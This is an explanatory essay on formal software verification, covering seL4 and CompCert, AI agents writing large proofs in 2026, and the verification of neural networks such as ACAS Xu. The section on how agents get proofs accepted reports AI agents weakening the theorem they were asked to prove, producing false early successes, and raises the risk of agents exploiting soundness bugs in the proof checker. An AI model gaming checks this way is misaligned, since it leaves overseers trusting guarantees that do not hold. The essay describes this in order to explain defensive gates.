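Proofs get longer much faster than programs do. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas (intermediate theorems) from four parts of the seL4 proofs and two other software projects, about 215,000 lines of Isabelle in all. They compared the number of definitions each lemma's statement depends on, directly or indirectly, with the number of lines needed to prove it, including the proofs of the lemmas it relies on. In every project, proof length grew with the square of statement size. Earlier work by the same group had found that effort grows in proportion to proof length, so effort should grow roughly with the square of specification size.

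*Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) explains informally why proofs grow faster than code. Proving n properties about k lines of code takes about n × k lines of proof, and larger systems have more of both. In seL4, every operation must preserve every invariant, so a new operation must be proved to preserve all the existing invariants, and a new invariant must be proved to hold across all the existing operations.

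The law fits the data only roughly. When the researchers simply counted definitions, the quadratic curve explained between 15 and 85 percent of the variation in proof length, depending on the project. The range rose to between 73 and 94 percent when they ignored definitions that a lemma mentions but its proof never uses, but nobody knows for certain which definitions those are until the proof exists. The curve was also much steeper for some projects than for others. A later study of Isabelle's public archive found a good fit in only about 50 of some 200 articles, though most of the best-fitting articles were about software.

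No such law can hold for every program. Matichuk's counterexample is a short program that asserts Fermat's last theorem for the numbers it receives. Proving that the assertion never fails is at least as hard as proving the theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

Where the law does hold, it gives engineers a strong reason to divide a system into modules. Suppose that verifying a specification of size S costs cS², where c varies from project to project. Then k equal modules cost

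k × c(S/k)² = cS²/k

and splitting a system into ten parts cuts the cost to a tenth. For example, seL4's proof took 11 person-years for a specification of 4,900 lines. At the same rate, a system with a 49,000-line specification would take 100 times as much work, or 1,100 person-years. Ten independent modules of 4,900 lines would take 110.

In practice, the modules need more specification in total than the undivided system, because each module's specification must also describe what it expects of its neighbours. If this makes every specification a quarter longer, each module takes 1.25² × 11, or about 17 person-years, and all ten take about 172. Somebody must then prove that the modules together do what the whole system should. These are only rough figures, because the researchers measured lemmas, not whole specifications.

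Heiser, who made the general form of this calculation, called it vastly over-simplified and did not expect splitting a kernel like seL4 into modules to reduce the effort of verifying it. He described a microkernel as what is left after all the easy parts are taken out. Almost everything in it depends on everything else, so much of the proof effort went into invariants about the whole kernel. The programs that run on top are easier to separate. In his group's LionsOS, most components have fewer than 500 lines, and the kernel enforces the boundaries between them. Heiser reported in 2026 that, in first attempts, verifying such components separately with automatic tools looked feasible.

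### Code designed for proof

In the same interview, Luke Muehlhauser asked Klein whether anyone was likely to verify a kernel of seL4's size that wasn't designed for verification. Klein thought it was possible but so much more expensive that it was unlikely, though better techniques might change this in five to ten years. He also thought this "post-mortem verification", a name he borrowed, was undesirable because a team that starts proving things after everything else is finished can do little about the serious problems it finds. Teams that plan for the proof from the beginning tend to choose designs that make it obvious why the system works, and in Klein's experience these designs were often better anyway.

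He attributed much of the benefit to abstraction, which he compared to the map of the London Underground. The map leaves out the bends in the tracks, which passengers don't need to find their way. seL4's abstract specification likewise leaves out implementation details, and proving integrity from it took a twentieth of the effort of the original proof.

WireGuard, a protocol that sets up an encrypted connection with a single exchange of messages, shows what can happen without such a design. The cryptographers Dowling and Paterson wanted to use standard techniques to analyse its key exchange separately from the data that follows. The protocol did not allow this, so they added another message and proved the altered version secure. Murray and van Oorschot (2018) pointed out in *BP* that this was awkward, because anyone who wanted the benefit of the proof had to give up the single exchange. The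 proof also did not settle whether the original protocol was secure.

Airbus's flight-control programs are a partial exception. Astrée's developers adapted the analyser to the regular structure of these programs, which Airbus had not written for Astrée.

### Proofs that keep up with the code

A proof applies to one version of a program, and changing a single line of code can invalidate much of the proof. The seL4 team has kept its proofs up to date for 17 years. By 2014, when Klein's *Proof engineering considered essential* was published, the proofs had doubled in length to about 400,000 lines. Maintaining them requires a permanent staff of specialists and a kernel that changes slowly. Pierce's team had neither for the SAFE operating system, whose code changed too quickly for a small group to verify.

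A guarantee can also stop applying to new hardware while the code stays the same. Real-time systems need an upper limit on response time, and Heiser's group once calculated one for seL4 from Arm's published figures for how long each instruction takes. Arm stopped publishing those figures, so the group could not extend the result to newer Arm processors. The group has recently repeated the analysis for open-source RISC-V designs, whose timing anyone can examine.

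Automatic methods are less affected by changes to the software. Engineers can rerun Astrée on a new version of a program within hours, and CompCert's proved checkers remain valid when programmers improve the algorithms being checked.

### Enough users to repay the cost

The seL4 team built a general-purpose kernel, although one for a single type of system would have been easier. Klein and colleagues explained in 2017 that they wanted the largest possible return on the verification. They verified the kernel's mechanisms once and let each system's designers decide which programs may use which resources, so the functional-correctness theorem covers every such system. Heiser judges that only an artefact that many systems can reuse justifies so much effort. CompCert's proof likewise covers every program compiled with it.

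The programs that Fonseca and colleagues studied lacked this advantage in the code that needed it most, which handled network and disk access. Each team had written its own version, so none benefited from the others' testing.

Reuse also fails when a theorem's assumptions don't suit the next user. In 2018, seL4's confidentiality theorem required designers to switch off interrupts from devices, because the kernel does not isolate one program's interrupts from another's. Programs then have to check each device repeatedly instead. Some designers only want to keep programs out of each other's memory and are not worried about leaks through interrupts, but the theorem did not apply to their systems unless they accepted the restriction. Murray and van Oorschot thought a weaker version without it might well be provable, but nobody had proved one.

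### What a proof assures

Toby Murray had worked on seL4's confidentiality proof, which gives weight to the general criticism that he and van Oorschot made. A proof is a deduction about a mathematical model, but a claim that a real system is secure can be supported only by observing the world. A proof alone therefore cannot establish that a system is secure, and a successful attack cannot refute the proof. In a Rowhammer attack, for example, a program accesses some memory cells so intensively that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Models of hardware usually assume that a cell changes only when something writes to it, so the theorem about the model is still true after the attack even though the computer is no longer safe.

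Readers can easily overestimate what a proof guarantees. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found more than 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with terms such as "unhackable" or "bug free", although the project's own website explained why its proofs don't guarantee this. Even experts have to work to understand what a theorem means. Pierce told Murray and van Oorschot that he needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

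Murray and van Oorschot also questioned whether the code changes and restrictions on use that a proof requires are the ones that would stop real attacks. Ideally, the two sets would be almost the same. Fixing a security hole that the proof uncovered belongs to both. WireGuard's proof required an additional message, but it was unclear whether that message would stop real attacks. Closing a timing leak would stop real attacks, but a proof doesn't require it if the model has no time in it. Some required changes may even do harm. For example, the fixed schedule that the team added to seL4 for its confidentiality proof might open new timing leaks. Murray and van Oorschot argued that nobody has measured how far the two sets overlap. Nor does anyone know how much a proof is worth when one of its many assumptions turns out to be false, although they doubted that its value disappears entirely.

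Klein gave the main reply in 2009, in a passage that Murray and van Oorschot quote. He argued that the proof takes 7,500 lines of C "out of the equation", so an attacker has to look for a way in through the assumptions. Defenders can look there too. Fonseca and colleagues applied this idea with testing tools that skip the proved code and focus on its boundary, which is usually only a few hundred lines. The tools detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

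seL4 provides a similar case. When Murray and his colleagues finished the confidentiality proof in late 2012, they warned in writing about hardware registers that the kernel never reads. If someone moved the kernel to a processor with additional registers of this kind and forgot to clear them, one program could leave a message there for another, and the proof might still hold. Within a month, their colleague Anna Lyons found such a leak. It was on the processor they had already verified, not on a new one. The team then used a detailed model of Arm's instruction set to find out whether any others existed.

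This reply works only for assumptions that somebody has recognised. Before 2018, hardly anyone thought to state the assumption that a processor leaves no traces in the cache when it runs instructions ahead of time on a guess. Spectre exploits those traces. But testing rests on unstated assumptions too, chiefly that the test inputs resemble real ones. Klein and colleagues described a kernel that writes a wrong entry into the tables that control access to memory. Tests could exercise every decision in the code, as aviation rules require at the highest level, and still miss the error. A proof usually leaves engineers with fewer places to check. Murray and van Oorschot noted that few people outside certification laboratories have a reason to check them, and aviation is one of the fields where certification requires it.

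The table compares how far each condition held for the kernel, the compiler and aircraft software.

| Condition | seL4 kernel | CompCert compiler | Aircraft software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification simpler than the code | Partly: long, but in simpler concepts than the C | Yes: one sentence about behaviour | Yes for run-time errors; nobody has one for safe flight as a whole |
| Code fixed, or changing with its proof | Yes, with specialists maintaining the proof | Yes; unproved algorithms with checkers can change freely | Yes: engineers can rerun Astrée on each version |
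| Code designed for proof | Yes | Yes: written in the proof assistant | Partly: regular generated code at Airbus, a rebuilt mission computer in HACMS |
| Surroundings that people can model | Mostly: the model omits time and caches | Yes: definitions of C and of the processor | Partly: sensors within set ranges, pilots who follow advice |
| Small size | Yes: about 10,000 lines | Yes: 15 short passes, each with its own proof | No for run-time errors (132,000 lines and more); yes for stronger properties |
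| Reuse that repays the cost | Yes: every system built on the kernel | Yes: every program it compiles | Partly: Airbus reuses the analyser, and HACMS reused seL4 |

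## Can AI-written proofs remove the limits of size and cost?

The seL4 proof took eleven person-years because people worked out and wrote almost all of it. In 2026, AI agents took over most of that writing. (An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running tools and reacting to the results.) Two researchers at MIT used agents to verify a whole operating-system kernel in 102 days. Anthropic proved that test programs for 123 software libraries never crash, and Google DeepMind proved security properties of the code behind Signal, the encrypted messenger. Nobody had designed this code for proof. Agents have made proofs much less work to write, but they have done far less to settle what a program should do or how its surroundings behave.

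### How an agent gets a proof accepted

Most of these projects use a similar loop. Take the program that returns the larger of two 32-bit numbers by subtracting one from the other:

1. A person writes the specification, or approves one that an agent has drafted. Here it is the three-clause version, for every pair of 32-bit numbers.
2. An agent proposes a proof, usually with intermediate lemmas and invariants of its own.
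3. The proof assistant checks the steps and reports any that fail. The agent revises the proof and tries again.
4. Sometimes the failure exposes a bug. This program returns the smaller number for 2 billion and minus 2 billion, so no proof exists until somebody fixes the code.
5. When a proof goes through, a *gate*, which is an ordinary program, confirms that the theorem is still the one the person approved. The proof assistant's checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

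*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) applies the loop to security software. It treats the agent as an unreliable producer of code and does not rely on the agent's judgment of whether the code is right. The prover's error messages often include a counterexample, like the pair of numbers above, which gives the agent a specific case to fix. The project also uses weaker checks for properties its proofs don't cover. It compares results with official test values, connects the software to independent programs such as OpenSSL, and measures whether running time depends on secret data.

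The gate is there because an agent can also get a proof by changing the claim being proved. In the example, it could add the assumption that a − b fits in 32 bits, and the proof would succeed without the program being fixed. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) reports a similar problem. Agents wrote proofs for two widely used cryptographic libraries and were not allowed to change the human-written specifications or the running code, but some early successes turned out to be false. The researchers concluded that a rule works only if a program enforces it, so they built gates that reject any change that weakens the claim or enlarges the trusted base. They acknowledged that the gates stop only the tricks somebody has thought of.

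The loop works like register allocation in CompCert, where unproved code searches for an assignment and a verified checker checks the result. Here a language model does the searching and a proof assistant does the checking. CompCert's checker handles only register assignments and has to run again for every program CompCert compiles, whereas a proof assistant can check a proof of any theorem, and one accepted proof covers every input to the program.

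### Bugs in the checker

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to make formal verification mainstream for this reason. He wrote of language models that "it doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", because the checker is a small, verified piece of code that an invalid proof could hardly get past.

For Lean, this was too optimistic. Its official checker, called the *kernel* (unrelated to an operating-system kernel), is a C++ program that nobody had proved correct. In August 2026 Lean's developers published two accounts of *soundness bugs* in it, which are bugs that let a checker accept a proof of a false statement. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so an agent that found a single such bug could "prove" any program correct. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, wrote in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective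 at finding vulnerabilities, including in the kernel.

Lean's developers responded in October by shipping four additional kernels and a command that rechecks a whole project with all of them. One of the four, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the program and the proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, meaning a mathematical structure in which all the accepted statements are true, so they cannot contradict each other. Con-leche is also quick, checking Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds on eight threads.

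The proof about con-leche also needed checking, which the official kernel did. The proof assumes that set theory is consistent, which brings back the Gödel problem from 2015 in a harmless form: a system strong enough for mathematics can be proved consistent only with an assumption from outside it. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime (the support code that compiled Lean programs need) could also still make con-leche go wrong. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into the programming language Rust, and proved that the translation, con-ron, refines con-leche's algorithm. An invalid proof that exploited a bug in Lean's compiler would probably fail in con-ron, because the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug.

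The kirancodes.me post *who watches the watchers* describes how random testing of a verified version of zlib, a compression library, exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. The fault was in the trusted base, as were most of the faults Fonseca's team had found.

### From single theorems to a whole kernel

The seL4 proofs contain about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, and researchers have long used them to test language models. In one early test, GPT-4 proved 20 percent of a selection of them, though nearly 40 percent of the selection had one-line proofs. In another, specially trained models proved 88 of 1,077. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, which appeared in July 2026, reported a score of 77.6 percent.

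The system behind that score uses a small model trained on the individual steps of existing proofs. The model generates several possible next steps, Isabelle tries each one, and other tools discard any that lead to a claim with a counterexample. The search continues from the most promising position, and if it gets stuck, the system tries Isabelle's own automatic prover. General-purpose models without this help did worse. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from late 2025, failed to prove the lemma about swapping two capabilities, which takes a human expert three steps. They misused seL4's specialised proof commands and cited lemmas that don't exist.

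A score of 77.6 percent would still leave about 4,500 of the 20,000 theorems to people, and a kernel proof is incomplete if even one lemma is missing. The benchmark also starts after people have done much of the hard thinking. They have already written the specification, chosen the 150 invariants, split the argument into lemmas and put them in a useful order. The test measures whether a model can fill in a step of a proof that people have planned. This is useful, and in the team's trials it cut the experts' proof-writing by about 80 percent, but the score is weak evidence of whether a model could verify a new kernel.

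Frans Kaashoek and Nickolai Zeldovich of MIT tried this with the Unix-style teaching kernel xv6. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* explains their theorem with an example. If a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few permitted error messages in reply. The proof has to cover everything between the keyboard and the screen, including the kernel, the command shell, the disk and eight processor cores working at once, as well as a power cut at any moment. The theorem also allows for unverified programs. Inside a sandbox, such a program may print anything until the next restart, but it cannot corrupt the kernel.

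The effort took 102 days, including inventing the proof framework. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for the proofs and many of the intermediate specifications. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or nearly 16,000 a day, so the agents must have written almost all of it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich laid out the overall plan in detail themselves and were heavily involved in designing the layers between the hardware and the top-level theorem. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They did not have to read the proofs, because Rocq checked them.

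An engineer at the verification company Galois had earlier reported a similar division of labour in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*. Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps, but it still needed him as a "project manager" for the formalization as a whole. According to a June presentation by the Lean FRO (2026), Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore took 27 working days to verify the part of the Move programming language that checks references to data. He estimated that it would have taken five or six months without AI. Claude did the routine cases and the repairs, but new proof strategies still required a person, and one of them took two days.

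### What 180 million lines of proof establish

Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, tried to use AI to prove properties of 123 libraries, and published the results in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the libraries all came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for *fuzzing* open-source software. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. It needs a *fuzz test*, a short program that takes raw input and passes it to the library. Developers had already written these tests, and the researchers had them turned into specifications. Each test, which had tried only some inputs, became a theorem that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB.

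Testing could not cover this, because an input of 64 MB has about 512 million bits, so there are 2^512,000,000 inputs of that length alone. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 fuzz tests and rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the test, so some theorems may be stronger than others. For example, a test might assert that compressing a file and decompressing it gives back the original.

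Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way that fuzzing had missed, and prepared fixes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. These bugs may be the most persuasive part of the result, since they show that the code had real errors for the theorems to rule out. But for most of the libraries, the proven property is as weak as the one Airbus proved about its flight controls. Anthropic went further with the Linux kernel's zlib code, which Claude proved meets the published standard for the format.

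Google DeepMind proved much stronger properties of a single program, libsignal, the reference implementation of Signal's protocol (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). The proofs cover two of its mechanisms: the handshake, in which two phones agree on a first secret key, and the Triple Ratchet, which keeps changing the keys as the conversation goes on. The theorems include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read yesterday's messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after a theft.

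The proofs apply to the unmodified code in compiled form, and the researchers say they are the first to connect such guarantees to the real code of a widely used cryptographic protocol. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs cover a small program built around libsignal for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library.

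The proof has about 6.5 million lines of Lean and rests on about 26,000 trusted lines of specifications and definitions of the processor's instructions. The summary of the company's blog post, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), gives a lower count of over three million lines, probably left over from an earlier stage of the work. *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), a German report published within minutes of the post, already gave over six million. It also repeated the company's statement that people had to review about one percent of the code. The 26,000 trusted lines are close to one percent of three million, but only 0.4 percent of 6.5 million.

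According to Schock, the process took four weeks. The researchers also tested it by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the code. Both times, the system proved that the altered version was insecure, though DeepMind had chosen the bugs itself. Reintroducing known bugs is a good way to check whether a specification is strong enough to expose mistakes. IronFleet's specification failed a similar test in 2017.

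### How far the cost and the size have moved

The table compares the three projects with the original seL4 proof.

| Project | Code | Property | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | 7,500 lines of C | does exactly what its specification describes | 200,000 |
| xv6, 2026 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly, after compilation | kernel cannot be corrupted; correct output for several commands | 1.6 million |
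| Libraries, 2026 | 239 compiled fuzz tests for 123 libraries | no crashes on inputs under 64 MB | about 180 million |
| Signal, 2026 | one compiled program for one-to-one messages | secrecy and authentication | about 6.5 million |

Labour costs have fallen a great deal. Even if Kaashoek and Zeldovich did nothing else for 102 days, they spent less than one person-year on a kernel about as long as seL4, which took eleven person-years. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from using agents, because the two experts had tools that did not exist in 2005, including an official mathematical model of the RISC-V processor, and their theorem covers neither confidentiality nor whether the system ever responds. A kernel that printed nothing would satisfy the theorem, so they also ran xv6 to check that it works. But xv6 was harder in other ways. The labour figure excludes the agents' computing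 costs.

xv6 was harder because nobody had prepared it for proof. It runs on several cores, with interrupts on inside the kernel, which seL4's designers had largely avoided. Apart from fixing the 11 bugs that the proof uncovered, Kaashoek and Zeldovich made only minor changes, such as disabling some unsafe code that students use for debugging. The libraries and Signal's code were ready-made as well. Klein's forecast that better techniques might make it affordable to verify a finished kernel has held up, although xv6 is a teaching kernel and presumably easier to follow than most.

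The evidence on size is much weaker. All the verified programs are small, and Anthropic's large total comes from many separate proofs. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. The proof for xv6, which has 8,725 instructions, took about 183 lines per instruction. This suggests that proving a stronger property of a concurrent program still takes several times more lines per instruction. Suppose a mainstream kernel is a thousand times as long as xv6. Its proof would have 1.6 billion lines if proof length grew in proportion to program size, and 1.6 trillion if it grew with the square of the size, as it roughly did for lemmas in the seL4 proofs.

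A computer has to check all that even if nobody reads it. Con-leche checked Mathlib's 2.5 million lines in 100 seconds. At that speed, 1.6 billion lines would take about 18 hours and 1.6 trillion about two years. These are crude estimates, but de Moura also lists scale among Lean's major concerns. One project already has more than 50 million lines, some mathematicians are proposing libraries of over a billion, and the way Lean passes proofs to its additional kernels does not work at that size. Dividing a program into modules therefore matters as much as it did before, and the agents still depend on people to divide it well.

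The cost of a proof also includes updating it when the code changes. Claude handled repairs in Sergey's project, and Breitner is updating con-leche's proof while his colleagues renovate Lean's official kernel. These projects provide a few months of experience, whereas specialists have kept seL4's proofs up to date for 17 years.

### Who writes the specification

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that cheap proofs have moved the bottleneck to specifications and models. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells expertise in both, but they have evidence. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude for a formal description of etcd, a program that keeps data consistent across several computers. Claude's description passed every check, but it closely followed the textbook description of the underlying protocol and had little to do with etcd itself. Across the leading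 AI models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the actual code.

If 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) is 9 × 5 = 45. In their smallest example, researchers gave a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean a deliberately wrong version, in which the answer is 51. The model's translation added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so in the form "if φ, then ψ" from the 2015 article, φ is never true and ψ can be anything. Lean will therefore accept a proof of the theorem. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would conclude that 3^(x+2) is 51. In another study, 89.5 percent of an agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled, but only 60.5 percent were faithful to the original.

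No checker can catch these mistakes, so people have to read the specifications. The company Succinct used Claude to formalise an argument about a cryptographic protocol and reported in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that most of the human labour went into statements and definitions, over dozens of rounds of review. A full protocol can mean auditing a thousand lines of Lean. Signal's trusted part is 26 times as long, so reading it carefully at a hundred lines an hour would take 260 hours, or more than six working weeks, which is longer than the agents took to produce the proof.

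The successes of 2026 mostly began with a specification that already existed in some other form. Developers had written the fuzz tests, an engineering standard defines the zlib format, cryptographers agreed years ago on what forward secrecy means, and Unix users know what "echo" should do. Agents helped translate these into formal language, and drafting a formal specification now takes much less work than it did for the seL4 team. But a faster prover doesn't help when nobody has worked out what a program should do.

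### Better models of the machine

All three projects verified compiled code instead of source code, which removes the compiler from the trusted base. Agents can do the whole proof at the level of machine instructions, which would be too tedious for people. Projects that verify source code have to trust more. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) lists the Rust compiler, two programs that translate Rust into Lean, and the faithfulness of each specification to its published standard among the things that must be trusted.

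The proofs still depend on a model of the processor, and this is the main practical limit of Anthropic's proofs. Anthropic's proofs cover code for RISC-V processors, with a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic conceded that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM", and with a different C library. People with ordinary PCs still benefit from fixes for the bugs that Claude found, but the guarantee doesn't cover the machine code they run. DeepMind's proofs are closer to practice because they cover 64-bit Arm, the instruction set of most phones.

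*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) shows why it is harder to verify programs on PCs. In the simple C library, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions on RISC-V. The common library picks a version optimised for the particular x86 processor, and the one Leip's team encountered had 316 instructions and 45 jumps. The security firm Zellic started work in mid-September 2026, using AI models and human experts. By the end of October, it had a proof covering every run of one complete x86 program, from launch to exit. The proof assumes that the program runs on the exact processor of the team's test machine, that the operating system never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside interferes with the program.

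Even official models contain mistakes. While verifying xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich found one in the RISC-V model that their theorem relied on. Most models also still leave out timing. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* covers code written to run in constant time, so that an attacker can't learn anything by timing it. The proofs show that this code computes the right results, but not that it runs in constant time.

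## Can a trained neural network be verified like a program?

A trained neural network is a program, and a proof about it could cover the code that trained it, the code that runs it, or the behaviour its weights produce. The methods behind seL4 and CompCert apply fairly well to the training code and the code that runs the network. Behaviour is much harder to verify. Researchers have proved strong properties of very small networks and weak properties of larger ones, but even these larger networks are far smaller than a language model.

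### Training code and running code

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The training program computes the *gradient*, which is how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Mistakes in gradient code are hard to spot, because a network may also learn poorly from bad data or an unsuitable design.

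In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) presented Certigrad, a training system that they wrote in Lean and proved correct. They illustrated the method with a wrong formula, 1/(1 + e^x), for the slope of log(1 + e^x). Lean reduced the claim to the false equation 1/(1 + e^x) = e^x/(1 + e^x), whose right-hand side is the correct formula.

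Certigrad can train models that make random choices as they run, so it has to estimate the gradient from samples. Its main theorem is that these estimates are right on average:

average of the estimated gradients = true gradient of the average loss

The proof of Certigrad exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code that saves intermediate results for reuse. The theorem is about exact real numbers, but Certigrad computes with rounded ones. The theorem also assumes that Eigen, the unproved library that does Certigrad's matrix arithmetic, is correct. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Certigrad took only 7 percent longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the data.

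None of this shows what a network trained with Certigrad will do. Suppose somebody trains one to read digits from examples in which every 7 is labelled 1. The gradients are correct and the loss falls, but the finished network reads 7 as 1. CompCert starts from a source program that already determines the right behaviour, whereas training starts from examples and a loss, so even a correct training program has no such behaviour to preserve.

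The code that runs a trained network is ordinary software, mostly matrix arithmetic, and engineers can verify it like any other program. Cryptographers have a different method that covers one answer at a time. A customer who sends a prompt to a company's language model can't tell whether the company ran the promised model or a cheaper version. *Sable* (2026) explains how the company could attach evidence that the output came from running the model on that prompt, using weights the company had publicly committed to and a random seed it did not choose. Earlier systems produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion parameters (roughly, weights) in under 15 minutes per answer. A proof can be valid even if the answer is harmful.

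### Weights without a design

In some ways, weights are ideal for proof. They are a finite list of numbers, they stay the same until somebody changes them, and anyone with the file can read every one. The program that uses them can be very short. In a simple network, each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, and replaces a negative total with zero. (This last step is called a *ReLU*.)

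The seL4 team could reason about more than numbers because their invariants describe capabilities and live objects, which programmers had created for a purpose. In a neural network, nobody knows in advance what the 140th neuron stands for, or whether it stands for anything, so there is nothing to write a lemma about. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, however hard the result is to explain.

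Without lemmas, a tool has to treat the network as one enormous formula.

### Two neurons, four cases

The following network has one input, x, and two hidden neurons, p and q. It is a variant of an example in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017).

p = max(0, x), q = max(0, −x), y = p + q

The specification is that y is at most 1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. Each neuron is either on, passing its total through, or off, giving zero. Once a tool has fixed which neurons are on, the network is a simple sum:

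| p | q | Possible x | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| off | on | −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

The specification holds in all four cases, so it holds for every x in the range. But the number of cases doubles with each neuron. A network with 300 neurons has 2^300 cases, about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Ranges like Astrée's avoid splitting into cases, but they are too imprecise here. They show only that p and q each lie between 0 and 1, so y is at most 2. The same imprecision caused Astrée's false alarm about a safe division. Bounding p and q with straight lines works better. For x between −1 and 1, p is never above the line (x + 1)/2, and q is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines gives y ≤ 1 without any cases.

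The leading tools pass such lines through the layers of a network. Each line overestimates its neuron somewhere (both are too high by a half at x = 0), and in a deep network the overestimates can build up until the final bound is useless. The tool then splits a neuron into its on and off cases and tries again on each one. In the worst case it has to split nearly every neuron. Katz and colleagues proved that this verification problem is *NP-complete*, which means that no known method solves every instance quickly.

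### Replacing a table with 45 networks

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its lookup table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which worried developers because certified flight computers have little memory. Researchers trained 45 networks to imitate the table, and together these take up less than 3 megabytes. The time until the aircraft reach the same altitude and the previous advisory determine which network runs. That network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories ("clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

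Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to cover every input a network can receive. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, and looks for an input that violates the requirement. It first allows neurons to have outputs that don't match their inputs, then repairs the mismatches one at a time. It splits a neuron into two cases only after repairing it five times. Once about 10 percent of the neurons had been split, the rest often needed no splitting. On eight simple test questions, Reluplex needed at most 93 seconds each, while the best general-purpose solver solved only three within the four-hour limit.

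The team then checked ten requirements, including these:

| Requirement | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | proved for all |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved |
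| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer |
| Large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | 1 | false |

The 41 proofs in the first row took about four and a half days of computing. The false result revealed an input on which the network disagreed with the table, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another requirement, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst option when the intruder is distant and slow, failed for 35 of the 36 networks reported. The developers decided that the networks were fine and the requirement was wrong, because the networks are designed to favor repeating their previous advice.

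These were real theorems about networks built for practical use, except that Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers. It limits the resulting errors, but Katz and colleagues did not claim that it could never give a wrong answer.

### The same networks in flight

Each of these theorems concerns a single piece of advice. The earlier proof about the ACAS X table addressed whether following the advice keeps aircraft apart, and Katz and colleagues hoped that somebody would connect the two kinds of result. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) used their own method to try to prove that following the networks' advice keeps aircraft apart.

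A whole flight is harder to analyse than a single piece of advice, because the system issues new advice every second and each turn changes the situation for the next. Bak and Tran added a step before the networks that rounds positions to 500 feet, speeds to 100 feet per second and headings to 1.5 degrees. They divided all possible collisions into 1,267,200 groups and worked backwards from each, one second at a time, running the networks at each step to find which earlier situations would have led there. If no path traced back from a collision reaches a start outside the system's range of 10 nautical miles, the rounded system is safe.

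They made every assumption in the system's favour. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. The search still found collisions, usually within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed them on the original networks without rounding, and the aircraft collided there too. (They counted it as a collision if two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally while at the same altitude.)

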